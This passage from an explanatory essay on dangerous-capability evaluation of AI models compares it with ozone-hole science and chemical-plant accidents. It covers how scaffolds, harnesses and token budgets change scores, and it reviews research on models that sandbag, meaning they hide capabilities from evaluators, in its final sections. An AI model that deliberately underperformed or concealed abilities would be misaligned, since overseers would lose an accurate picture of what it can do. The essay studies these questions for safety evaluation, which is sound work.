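The forecast was a global average for the distant future, while the observation covered one month at one place, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The global average fell by about 5% at its lowest in the early 1990s, so the forecast was of the right order of magnitude for the planet as a whole, but it gave no indication of the hole. A fairer comparison is with the lower stratosphere over Antarctica in spring, where gas-phase chemistry predicts very little ozone loss and balloons later recorded almost complete loss at some heights.

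The missing ingredient was a surface. Most chlorine in the lower stratosphere sits in two fairly harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which hardly react with each other as gases. Modellers had generally assumed that the stratosphere contained too few particles for surface reactions to matter. But the Antarctic winter is cold enough for thin clouds to form there. In 1986 Susan Solomon, Rolando Garcia, Rowland and Donald Wuebbles proposed that the two compounds react on the cloud particles:

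HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

Spring sunlight splits the resulting chlorine gas into atoms, which attack ozone. That still left the shortage of free oxygen atoms. In 1987 Luisa and Mario Molina described a cycle that doesn't need them, in which two chlorine monoxide molecules join to form a dimer:

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

The dimer forms at a rate proportional to the square of the chlorine monoxide concentration, so a hundredfold increase makes it form 10,000 times as fast. It also falls apart easily when warm, so the cycle works best in the cold. As in the Arrhenius example, a process that hardly matters under ordinary conditions becomes dominant under others, but here the temperature has to fall.

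Laboratory experiments published in 1987 confirmed that the cloud reaction is fast on ice. That August and September, a NASA research aircraft flew from Chile into the Antarctic air, carrying an instrument built by James Anderson's group at Harvard. Chlorine monoxide rose to roughly a hundred times its normal level inside the cold region. Much of the ozone there was still intact in late August, but by mid-September it had dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide rose, as the chlorine explanation predicts. Other researchers had suggested that rising air was diluting the ozone or that solar activity was producing nitrogen compounds that destroyed it, but measurements showed sinking air and unusually low levels of those compounds.

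Cloud reactions destroy ozone indirectly, by releasing chlorine, and without CFCs there would be far less chlorine to release. The hole needs both the clouds and the CFCs, so there is no good way to say what fraction of it is due to each. But adding the surface reactions and the dimer cycle to a model that had shown almost no spring ozone loss made it produce a hole.

### The 2007 dispute

Twenty years later, laboratory measurements cast doubt on this explanation. In 2007, Francis Pope and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published measurements of how strongly the chlorine monoxide dimer absorbs ultraviolet light. Their values implied that sunlight splits the dimer several times more slowly than chemists had thought. Since that step limits how fast the cycle can run, the known chemistry could no longer account for the observed ozone loss. The atmospheric scientist Markus Rex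 estimated at the time that an unknown mechanism would have to cause about 60% of polar ozone destruction.

The 2007 measurement seemed to show that another dominant pathway was missing, but Pope's team had probably overcorrected for chlorine gas, which is present in samples of the dimer and absorbs some of the same wavelengths. In 2009 Hsueh-Ying Chen and colleagues in Taiwan avoided the need for this correction. They fired a laser at a beam of molecules and used a mass spectrometer to count how many dimers it destroyed. Chlorine gas has a different mass, so it couldn't contaminate the count. They found absorption strong enough for the existing models, as did other groups using different methods.

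In both 1985 and 2007, scientists had a model that produced much less ozone loss than they observed in the atmosphere. The 1985 model lacked a set of reactions, while the 2007 model included all the reactions but had the wrong value for one number. Scientists can use the gap between prediction and observation to measure how much remains to be explained, but they can't tell from the gap whether the model is missing a pathway or has a bad value for a known one.

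### Why the tests and models missed them

Of the three cases, only T2's is mainly about a limited test range. Heating a sealed sample about twenty degrees further would probably have exposed the problem. A wider temperature range would not have helped with ozone, because a gas-phase experiment contains no cloud particles at any temperature. The modellers needed a different kind of experiment. At Givaudan the temperature range was fine, but the overlooked condition was a closed vessel.

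Givaudan is the clearest case of people applying a result to conditions it did not cover. The plant copied a relief size from an older reactor without knowing what that size was meant to handle. It also assumed that a warning about one recipe applied only to that recipe. T2 relied on a one-litre vessel to judge how much cooling a reactor needs. The relief size and the cooling figure may both have been right for the equipment they came from.

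Past success misled people at both plants. Givaudan's operators had made the same product in Reactor 6 at least four times in the preceding month. T2 had completed 133 batches at the larger size without an explosion. If every batch carried the same independent chance of exploding, that record would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance as high as about 2.2% per batch. T2 was making three batches a week by the end, so that would mean three or four explosions a year.

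Even this calculation gives the batch record too much weight, because a batch in which the cooling works provides almost no evidence about what happens when it stops. The informative batches were the early ones that overheated, and T2 treated those as start-up problems.

It is much harder to say how often omissions like these lead to disaster. T2 and Givaudan are on record because they exploded. An earlier study by the Board counted 167 serious reactive-chemical incidents in the United States between 1980 and mid-2001, about 35% of them runaway reactions. That count can't show how often skipping tests leads to an accident, because it leaves out every plant that skipped the same tests and never had one.

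## How much do tools, scaffolds and computing budgets change a measured capability?

Unlike accident investigators, AI evaluators can repeat a test with one part of the setup changed, and report the result whether or not the change made a difference. The effects they have measured range from almost nothing to nearly all of a model's score.

### Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models, and its researchers concluded that models were still poor at exploiting memory errors in software. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. A model received a program's source code and had to reply with an input that would trigger the flaw, without first writing out its reasoning or running the program.

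Their own setup, Naptime, let the model work more like a human researcher. The model could browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, taking up to 16 steps per attempt. The system automatically checked whether each attempt had worked. The top score on "buffer overflow" tests, where the model has to make a program write past the end of its allotted memory, rose from 0.05 to 1.00. On "advanced memory corruption" tests, it rose from 0.24 to 0.76.

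These well-known figures reflect several changes at once. The new scores count a task as solved if any of up to 20 attempts succeeded, while the old ones came from single attempts. Glazunov and Brand also ran the original prompt 20 times, so readers can separate the effect of repetition from the effect of Naptime.

| Test and model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
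|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Buffer overflow, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| The same, with an easy shortcut removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, Naptime accounted for most of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement, even with one attempt. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from it. Smaller models struggled to chain the tools together, but some of them had also misunderstood the task. Gemini 1.5 Flash, another small model, scored 0.26 with Naptime and 20 attempts, and 0.72 once the prompt told it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

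The memory corruption result is much weaker than the headline figures suggest. The baseline of 0.24 doesn't match any model in Glazunov and Brand's table, where GPT-4 Turbo starts at 0.16. They then added a crash detector that catches memory errors more reliably, which alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score to the 0.32 in the table. Some of the programs also had an unintended flaw that made them easy to crash. Naptime raised the score from 0.32 to 0.55 when they removed the flaw and used the detector and 20 attempts for both scores.

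Naptime gave models room to reason, tools including a debugger, and the results of running the program. Glazunov and Brand did not remove these one at a time, so their results don't show how much the debugger contributed.

METR found a smaller effect from scaffolding the same year, on 195 tasks that were mostly not about security. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 had raised its success rate from 5% to 30%. METR improved the prompts and tools and had a second model choose among eight possible actions at each step, but this raised the rate only to 38%, an increase that was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to get dramatic gains from a model already trained to act as an agent. But two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so it was easy to lose performance by accident.

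### Three scaffolds on the same questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds across five newer models. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web research, file reading and multi-step reasoning. It exercises skills that many dangerous capabilities need, though it doesn't test those capabilities themselves. Starace used 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each, and published his predictions before collecting the data.

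The first scaffold was ReAct, a common loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. The second split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, with the same model in all three roles. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without tools and then carried it out in a fresh prompt.

The table below shows accuracy on the harder questions, counting unfinished attempts as wrong. The last two columns show gaps in percentage points, calculated from unrounded scores.

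| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor, rater | Plan, then execute | Largest gap | Gap between the last two scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% | 22% | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 60% | 10 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% | 66% | 14 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 4 |

On the easier questions, the largest gap between scaffolds ranged from 4 points for GPT-5.5 to 23 for Haiku. No scaffold was best for every model. Planning first gave Gemini its highest score at both difficulty levels but gave Haiku its lowest.

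Starace's headline figure is a gap of 28 points, for Opus on the harder questions. That figure leaves out many attempts that ended early because of a fault in how Anthropic's software handled web pages, all of them with the second and third scaffolds. Leaving them out raises Opus's best score to 84%. If they count as failures instead, the gap is 14 points. Counting them as failures attributes a software fault to the scaffold, but leaving them out assumes they would have succeeded as often as the rest. They may have been harder than average, because the fault tended to appear in long runs, after the system had started deleting old tool calls. The real gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

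A larger problem is that the scaffolds had unequal tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct mixes the effects of the loop and the tools. The last column of the table compares only the two scaffolds with identical tools. Opus's gap between them was 4 points, or about 1 without the faulty attempts. Most of the 28 points could therefore have come from the tools.

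Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to scaffolding, but rejected the prediction largely because Opus gained so much over ReAct. With equal tools, Haiku, the weakest model, has by far the largest gap, which is closer to what he predicted. Gemini's 11-point gap doesn't fit the pattern well, and with only 86 questions the smaller gaps are hard to distinguish from noise.

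The number of tool calls was a poor predictor of success. ReAct averaged 22 per attempt on the harder questions, compared with about 6 when the model planned first. Better setups did not always cost more either, as Gemini's best configuration was the cheapest of all, at about $0.23 per correct answer. To save money, Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the gaps might be different under the settings most people use.

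### When a scaffold has little to add

The effects were much smaller in a study of safety scores. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models questions about social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) and unnecessary refusals. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored responses. Averaged over models and benchmarks, scores with ReAct and with a scaffold that included a critic were each within 2 points of the scores for direct answers. The map-reduce scaffold lowered measured safety by 7.3 points.

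Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each part to the model in a separate call and combines the replies. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but the splitting step usually dropped the answer options, which unintentionally made the questions open-ended.

Question format alone affects measured safety. When Gringras asked the same questions without answer options, measured safety rose by about 5 points on bias and 20 on sycophancy. Part of that may come from the scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones. He also tested a scaffold that passed the whole question to three copies of the model and combined their answers. With the format held fixed, the scaffold made almost no difference. On multiple-choice questions, models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without it. On open-ended questions,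 they gave 837 with it and 843 without it.

Gringras's questions gave scaffolds less room to help than GAIA's did, so his result doesn't show that scaffolds matter less than Starace found. GAIA questions require information that the model has to find. Gringras's questions already contained what the model needed, and his ReAct scaffold offered only a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt itself. Models used a tool in about a quarter of the ReAct runs. His questions also required only one short answer, and a scaffold can't reveal much hidden ability on such a task.

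The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Testing only one of these models would not have revealed the direction or size of the change in the other.

### One model, two scores

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions that measures how efficiently a player works out the rules and wins. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

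The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses a long history into a summary (compaction). The two headline scores also used different reasoning settings, with 62.7% at the maximum and 99.9% one or two steps below. When both harnesses used the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other. At the low setting, they were 17.5% and 98.0%. The change of harness therefore accounted for over a third of the higher score at the maximum setting and about four-fifths at the low setting.

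OpenAI had found a similar problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and eventually cut off its oldest moves as well. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that finding, but ARC Prize itself ran the later tests of Astra.

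ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. In that comparison, Astra ran with OpenAI's features and Sol ran without them. On the standard harness, Astra led Sol by about 55 points instead of 92.

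The better harness is usually the relevant one for a dangerous-capability evaluation. OpenAI offers both settings to customers who build on its models, so someone trying to misuse the model could turn them on without special skill.

### How much difference does a larger budget make?

In METR's 2024 experiments, agents stopped improving before they reached the limit of 500,000 tokens per task. Newer models keep improving beyond that limit, at least on cyber tasks. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that AISI and the security company Irregular had each rerun some of their private tests with far larger token budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction so that a model could keep working after its context window filled up. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50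 million tokens.

Those runs cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. Older models also gained from the extra tokens, but newer ones gained more.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the work beyond security. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Every model used the same simple scaffold and attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. In one, feedback after each answer showed whether it was correct. In the other, the feedback confirmed only that the answer had been saved. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

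The researchers then compared each benchmark's usual budget with their own larger one:

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
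| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems. The gains in software engineering were small partly because the comparison starts from the benchmarks' usual budgets, which already allow millions of tokens and capture most of the benefit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%.

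McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's results on 71 narrow cyber tasks, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. All ten models tested on these tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Newer models improved mainly by solving tasks that earlier ones never solved and by succeeding more consistently. They didn't always need fewer tokens. Testing with a fixed token budget can therefore miss more of what a newer model can do, even if that budget was large enough for the previous one.

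### From two hours to fourteen

AISI also estimates time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long an expert would need for tasks that the model completes at a set success rate, here 80%. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

A low token budget affects long tasks first. On AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any model used to solve a task rose roughly in line with the time a person would need. AISI estimates that doubling the human time multiplies the tokens required by about 1.6 to 2. A model can fail a day-long task because it ran out of tokens, and the result looks the same as a lack of skill.

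The direction of this finding is convincing, but the 14-hour figure is shaky. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published earlier in 2026, the longest task in the set took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is longer than any task it tested. Two of the newest models had already solved nearly all of the six longest tasks with the smaller budget, leaving too few failures to show where their ability ends.

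AISI knew that 2.5 million tokens was a low limit, but kept it to compare models over time and because success rates without a limit were too high to estimate a horizon. This is a reasonable way to track progress, but the resulting number is a bad estimate of what an attacker could do. The measured pace of progress also depends on the budget. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the estimated doubling time was more than a third shorter.

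### An attack with 32 steps

Testing tasks separately can't show whether a model could carry out a long attack from beginning to end. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to compromise fully. The paper estimated that an expert would need 14 hours, and AISI later revised this to about 20. A second, 7-step simulation involved an industrial control system.

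Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and the curves had not levelled off. But newer models made a bigger difference. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (released in August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

The best run in that study reached step 22. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later completed the whole network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack in 3 of 10. AISI found that no model finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded partial progress but no complete attacks.

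By the standard for omitted pathways, this result shows that the extra tokens were necessary for a complete attack. They may not have supplied most of the capability, since older models had the same tokens and still failed. The simulated networks were also undefended, and the model started with access to them, so a budget large enough for The Last Ones might not be enough for a defended network.

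### How to read a curve that is still rising

McFadyen and colleagues plot cumulative performance against token budget. For a task that a model either solves or fails, the curve shows the share of attempts that have produced a correct answer within each budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model could do with the same setup and more tokens.

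They measure the remaining slope by comparing the score at the limit, B, with the score at half the limit:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The result, g, is the number of percentage points the model would gain from ten times as many tokens if it kept improving at the same rate. Suppose a model scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 42% at 50 million. Dividing the 2-point gain by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, gives a g of about 6.6 points. McFadyen and colleagues treat any g below 1 point as levelling off, which corresponds to a gain of less than about 0.3 points over the last doubling.

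The graphs use a logarithmic scale for tokens, so a straight line makes the cost appear to rise more slowly than it does. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. If the trend continued, four more doublings would raise its score to about 52% at 800 million tokens. A run of that length would cost about $160 at the prices AISI paid.

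Such a projection can't replace a measurement, because a curve can flatten just past the point where the test stopped. But it does show why attackers and evaluators may choose different budgets. An attacker with one valuable target could easily spend $160. At that price per run, an evaluator running 71 tasks five times each would spend nearly $57,000 per model, compared with about $3,600 at the lower budget.

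Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is so small that almost no attempts succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget that minimizes cost per success would suit a criminal who doesn't care which of many targets he breaks into. But a government after one particular network would probably spend well beyond that budget, so it isn't necessarily the right one for a test.

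A flat curve can be misleading too, because the models may simply have stopped working. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Almost every run ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and hardly any reached the limit of 10 million tokens, so the curve stays flat after the runs ended. This setup couldn't get the models to use the extra tokens productively, which might be because they lacked the medical knowledge, or because a different scaffold or a better grader was needed.

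When the same total budget was split among ten separate attempts, the proportion of HealthBench tasks with at least one answer above a middling score rose from 50% to 78%. The split added only 3 to 6 points on the two software benchmarks and FrontierMath, probably because those tasks need long, uninterrupted work.

### When the test tells the model it is right

That HealthBench result counts the best of ten answers, and a patient has no grader to pick it out. Most of the curves have a similar weakness, because they count a task as solved from the model's first correct answer, even if the model later changes it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers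 and the scores didn't change.

Telling the model whether its answer is right can raise the score further. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The difference was much smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where a model can already test its own code: repeated submissions added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. Feedback had no significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

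Whether correctness feedback is realistic depends on the threat model. A person trying to break into a computer usually finds out whether an attempt worked, so the feedback seems fair for many cyber tasks. All of the budget results on AISI's 71 cyber tasks and The Last Ones that McFadyen and colleagues used came from runs with this feedback. Someone asking a model how to make a dangerous chemical can't check each answer as easily, and may need to run an expensive or hazardous experiment. A score from hundreds of graded guesses would exaggerate how much the model helps that person.

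Even for cyberattacks, failure has milder consequences in the test than on a real network, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders and end the attack. A wrong answer in the test only uses a few tokens.

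## When does failure in a test show that a capability is absent?

When a model succeeds at a task, it has the capability in that setup, unless it cheated or the scoring was wrong. Failure is good evidence that the model lacks the capability only if the evaluators would probably have found the capability had it been there.

### How much evidence a failure provides

Let d be the detection probability, the chance that a test reveals a capability when the model has it. Assume there are no false positives, so a model without the capability always fails. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a failure is in the two cases:

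P(failure if capable) / P(failure if not capable) = (1 − d) / 1 = 1 − d

By Bayes' rule, evaluators multiply their prior odds that the model is capable by this ratio. If they started with a probability p, then after a failure they should believe:

P(capable after failure) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If evaluators initially put the probability that a model has a capability at 50%, and the model then fails a test that detects 90% of real capabilities, the probability falls to about 9%. If the test detects only 30%, the probability falls only to about 41%, so the evaluators have learned very little.

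| Prior probability | After failure, d = 30% | After failure, d = 90% | After failure, d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 86% | 47% | 8% |

A 90% prior that the capability is present might suit a new model whose predecessor nearly passed. If the new model then fails a test that catches nine capabilities in ten, the odds that it has the capability are still almost even.

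Repeating a weak test helps only if the repeats can fail for different reasons. Seven independent methods that each detect 30% of capabilities together detect slightly more than one method that detects 90%. But if ten runs all stop at the same low token limit, the last nine add almost no evidence.

Evaluators rarely know d, the probability that their method would reveal a capability the model has. Suppose they think d is equally likely to be 90% or 30%, and they start with a 50% probability that the model has the capability. After a failure, that probability falls to about 29%. This is a little more than the average of 9% and 41%, the results if d were known to be 90% or 30%, because the failure also makes it more likely that d is 30%.

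### What the test is meant to rule out

The detection probability that evaluators need depends on what might bring the capability out. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it (training it further). Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most the model might do if unfamiliar inputs in real use bring out behaviour that the test inputs did not.

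To estimate the most that human adversaries could do with a model, a developer can have a red team try first and assume the adversaries could do no better. This holds only if the red team has at least as much skill, labour and other resources as the adversaries, and the model and its surroundings stay the same. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber and outperform all the lone-wolf terrorists likely to try. The result goes out of date as better scaffolds and training methods appear. The developer can rerun the tests, but it can restrict access in response only if it has kept the model on its own servers. Once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model), it can't take the model back.

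It is harder to set an upper limit on the capabilities that deployment might bring out, because evaluators have no outside attacker whose efforts they can match. The model may deliberately underperform (sandbag), or it may do badly for a more ordinary reason, such as imitating how a person would do the task.

A developer that relies on prompting usually tests a helpful-only version of the model, which it has trained to comply with every request. Its argument that failure shows the capability is absent needs three premises: it has listed the plausible causes of underperformance, helpful-only training has removed most of them, and the rest are unlikely. The list of causes can be incomplete, like any list of pathways. Helpful-only training probably removes a general reluctance to cause harm, which would appear on many tasks, but it can miss underperformance limited to a few important tasks.

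Redwood Research suggests arguing that such targeted sandbagging is unlikely by checking whether the model can think of the strategy, whether its scores depart from the trend of earlier models, and whether it does unusually badly on easy problems. Redwood thought the models of the time were barely capable of the reasoning involved. This is less reassuring now, because Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back in training when they have enough information about it.

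Fine-tuning a model for the specific capability needs different premises. A model that would underperform on the test tasks must also underperform on the training tasks, the training must penalize this, and the penalty must actually remove it. Each can fail:

- The training tasks may not include the one that matters. Redwood imagines ten dangerous tasks, with five used for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms only on collusion (secretly cooperating with other AI systems), a random split has a 50% chance of putting that task in the test half, where the training may not affect it.
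- Human examples may be worse than the model's best work, so imitating them can hold it back. On one AI research benchmark, models checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did.
- The developer may have too few examples. With reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good attempts, the model may never try the strategy that would earn the reward.

### Experiments with hidden capabilities

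To estimate a detection probability, researchers need models that certainly have a capability they don't show. Few natural examples are known, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made some for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained language models to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They measured what each model could do with the password, then tried to recover that performance without it.

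On one definition, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary isn't, because the prompt then supplies the capability.

The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, worked very well when the examples were good. On tasks with long answers, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a short answer gives the model less to learn from. Training on examples from one subject usually recovered performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password.

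Bad examples from a weaker model left part of the capability hidden, no matter how many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, because those tests relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which is useful when evaluators can recognize a right answer but can't supply one. It recovered most of the coding ability but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model's answers were so poor that there was little to reward. Jang and colleagues later trained models specifically to avoid successful strategies. Those models resisted reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning quickly restored the ability.

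*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared a wider range of methods. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden capabilities, but activation steering, which changes a model's internal values as it runs, could not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked.

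Le and colleagues dispute the finding on steering. The earlier method added a push to the model's internal values, while theirs sets a value to the level it has when the model performs honestly. On eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores on multiple-choice questions. In a model they examined closely, accuracy stayed low until the value was roughly 60% of the way to the honest level, then rose sharply. A push that is slightly too weak can therefore fail to raise accuracy, and evaluators could easily conclude that the capability is absent.

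On three of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, the new method recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap. It failed on "circuit-broken" models, whose training continually disrupts the internal activity that the method is meant to restore.

The comparison with fine-tuning is somewhat biased in favor of steering, because Le and colleagues learned the honest level in the password experiments by running the same model with its password, which Greenblatt and colleagues had deliberately avoided. Evaluators of an ordinary model would need to get examples of honest performance some other way. Supervised fine-tuning is still the most widely adopted approach, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

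### When the evaluators don't know what to look for

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tasks unless the input contained a trigger. The other team did not know which models these were and had 160 person-hours to find them using transcripts, prompts and measurements of internal activity.

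The second team classified one model out of five correctly. It was confident that only Cedar was fit for deployment, but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers. Cedar had learned to imitate a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. This result weakens the argument that an unsuspicious pattern of scores makes sandbagging unlikely.

The team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. It caught Cedar but became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, and finished with two out of five correct. Lack of time was part of the problem. The team never trained the other sandbagger on the hacking tasks where it underperformed, and later analysis suggests this training would probably have exposed it.

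One correct demonstration of the relevant task restored both sandbagging models to full performance. Demonstrations of tasks on which they weren't underperforming didn't help, which fits Redwood's premise that the training tasks must include the problem. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that examples from subjects outside the original locking were not very effective.

Training also raised the scores of some honest models, so it is a poor way to detect sandbagging. That matters much less to evaluators who only want to know what a model can do, since they can use the higher score whether or not the model was sandbagging.

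### From artificial cases to ordinary models

These experiments suggest that evaluators are highly likely to detect a model's existing ability to do a task when they have a correct example to train it on. They provide weaker evidence about ordinary models.

Researchers built nearly all the test models to underperform according to a simple rule, but a real model's reasons for underperforming might depend on context in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained most of their models specifically to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. In their experiment with very small models, undoing a lock present from the start of training took two to four times as much data as undoing one added later, though the amount was still small.

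Redwood Research doesn't expect the cause of underperformance to matter much for fine-tuning, because training should be able to remove any simple habit with few examples. Results so far mostly support this. The cause seems to matter more for steering. Le and colleagues found that locks created by prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each left a different internal pattern, and that a correction learned from a prompt-induced lock did not work on a fine-tuned one.

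Researchers also can't hide a capability that they don't know how to bring out. Their experiments therefore show whether a method can restore performance already observed, but not whether it would find a skill beyond anything humans can demonstrate. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable in the second case.

The experiments also don't cover what a model could do with better tools. Suppose that fine-tuning overcomes concealment 90% of the time, but the test's scaffold is good enough to show the capability only half the time. If the two are independent, the test has a 45% chance of detecting the capability when it is present. A failure would then lower the probability that the model has the capability from 50% to 35%. Evaluators who used only the 90% figure would lower it to 9%.

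### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous the larger model could become (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained it to stop refusing harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

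The retrained model was compared with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" capability level in its safety policy. On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On SecureBio's tests, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It never beat o3 in cybersecurity.

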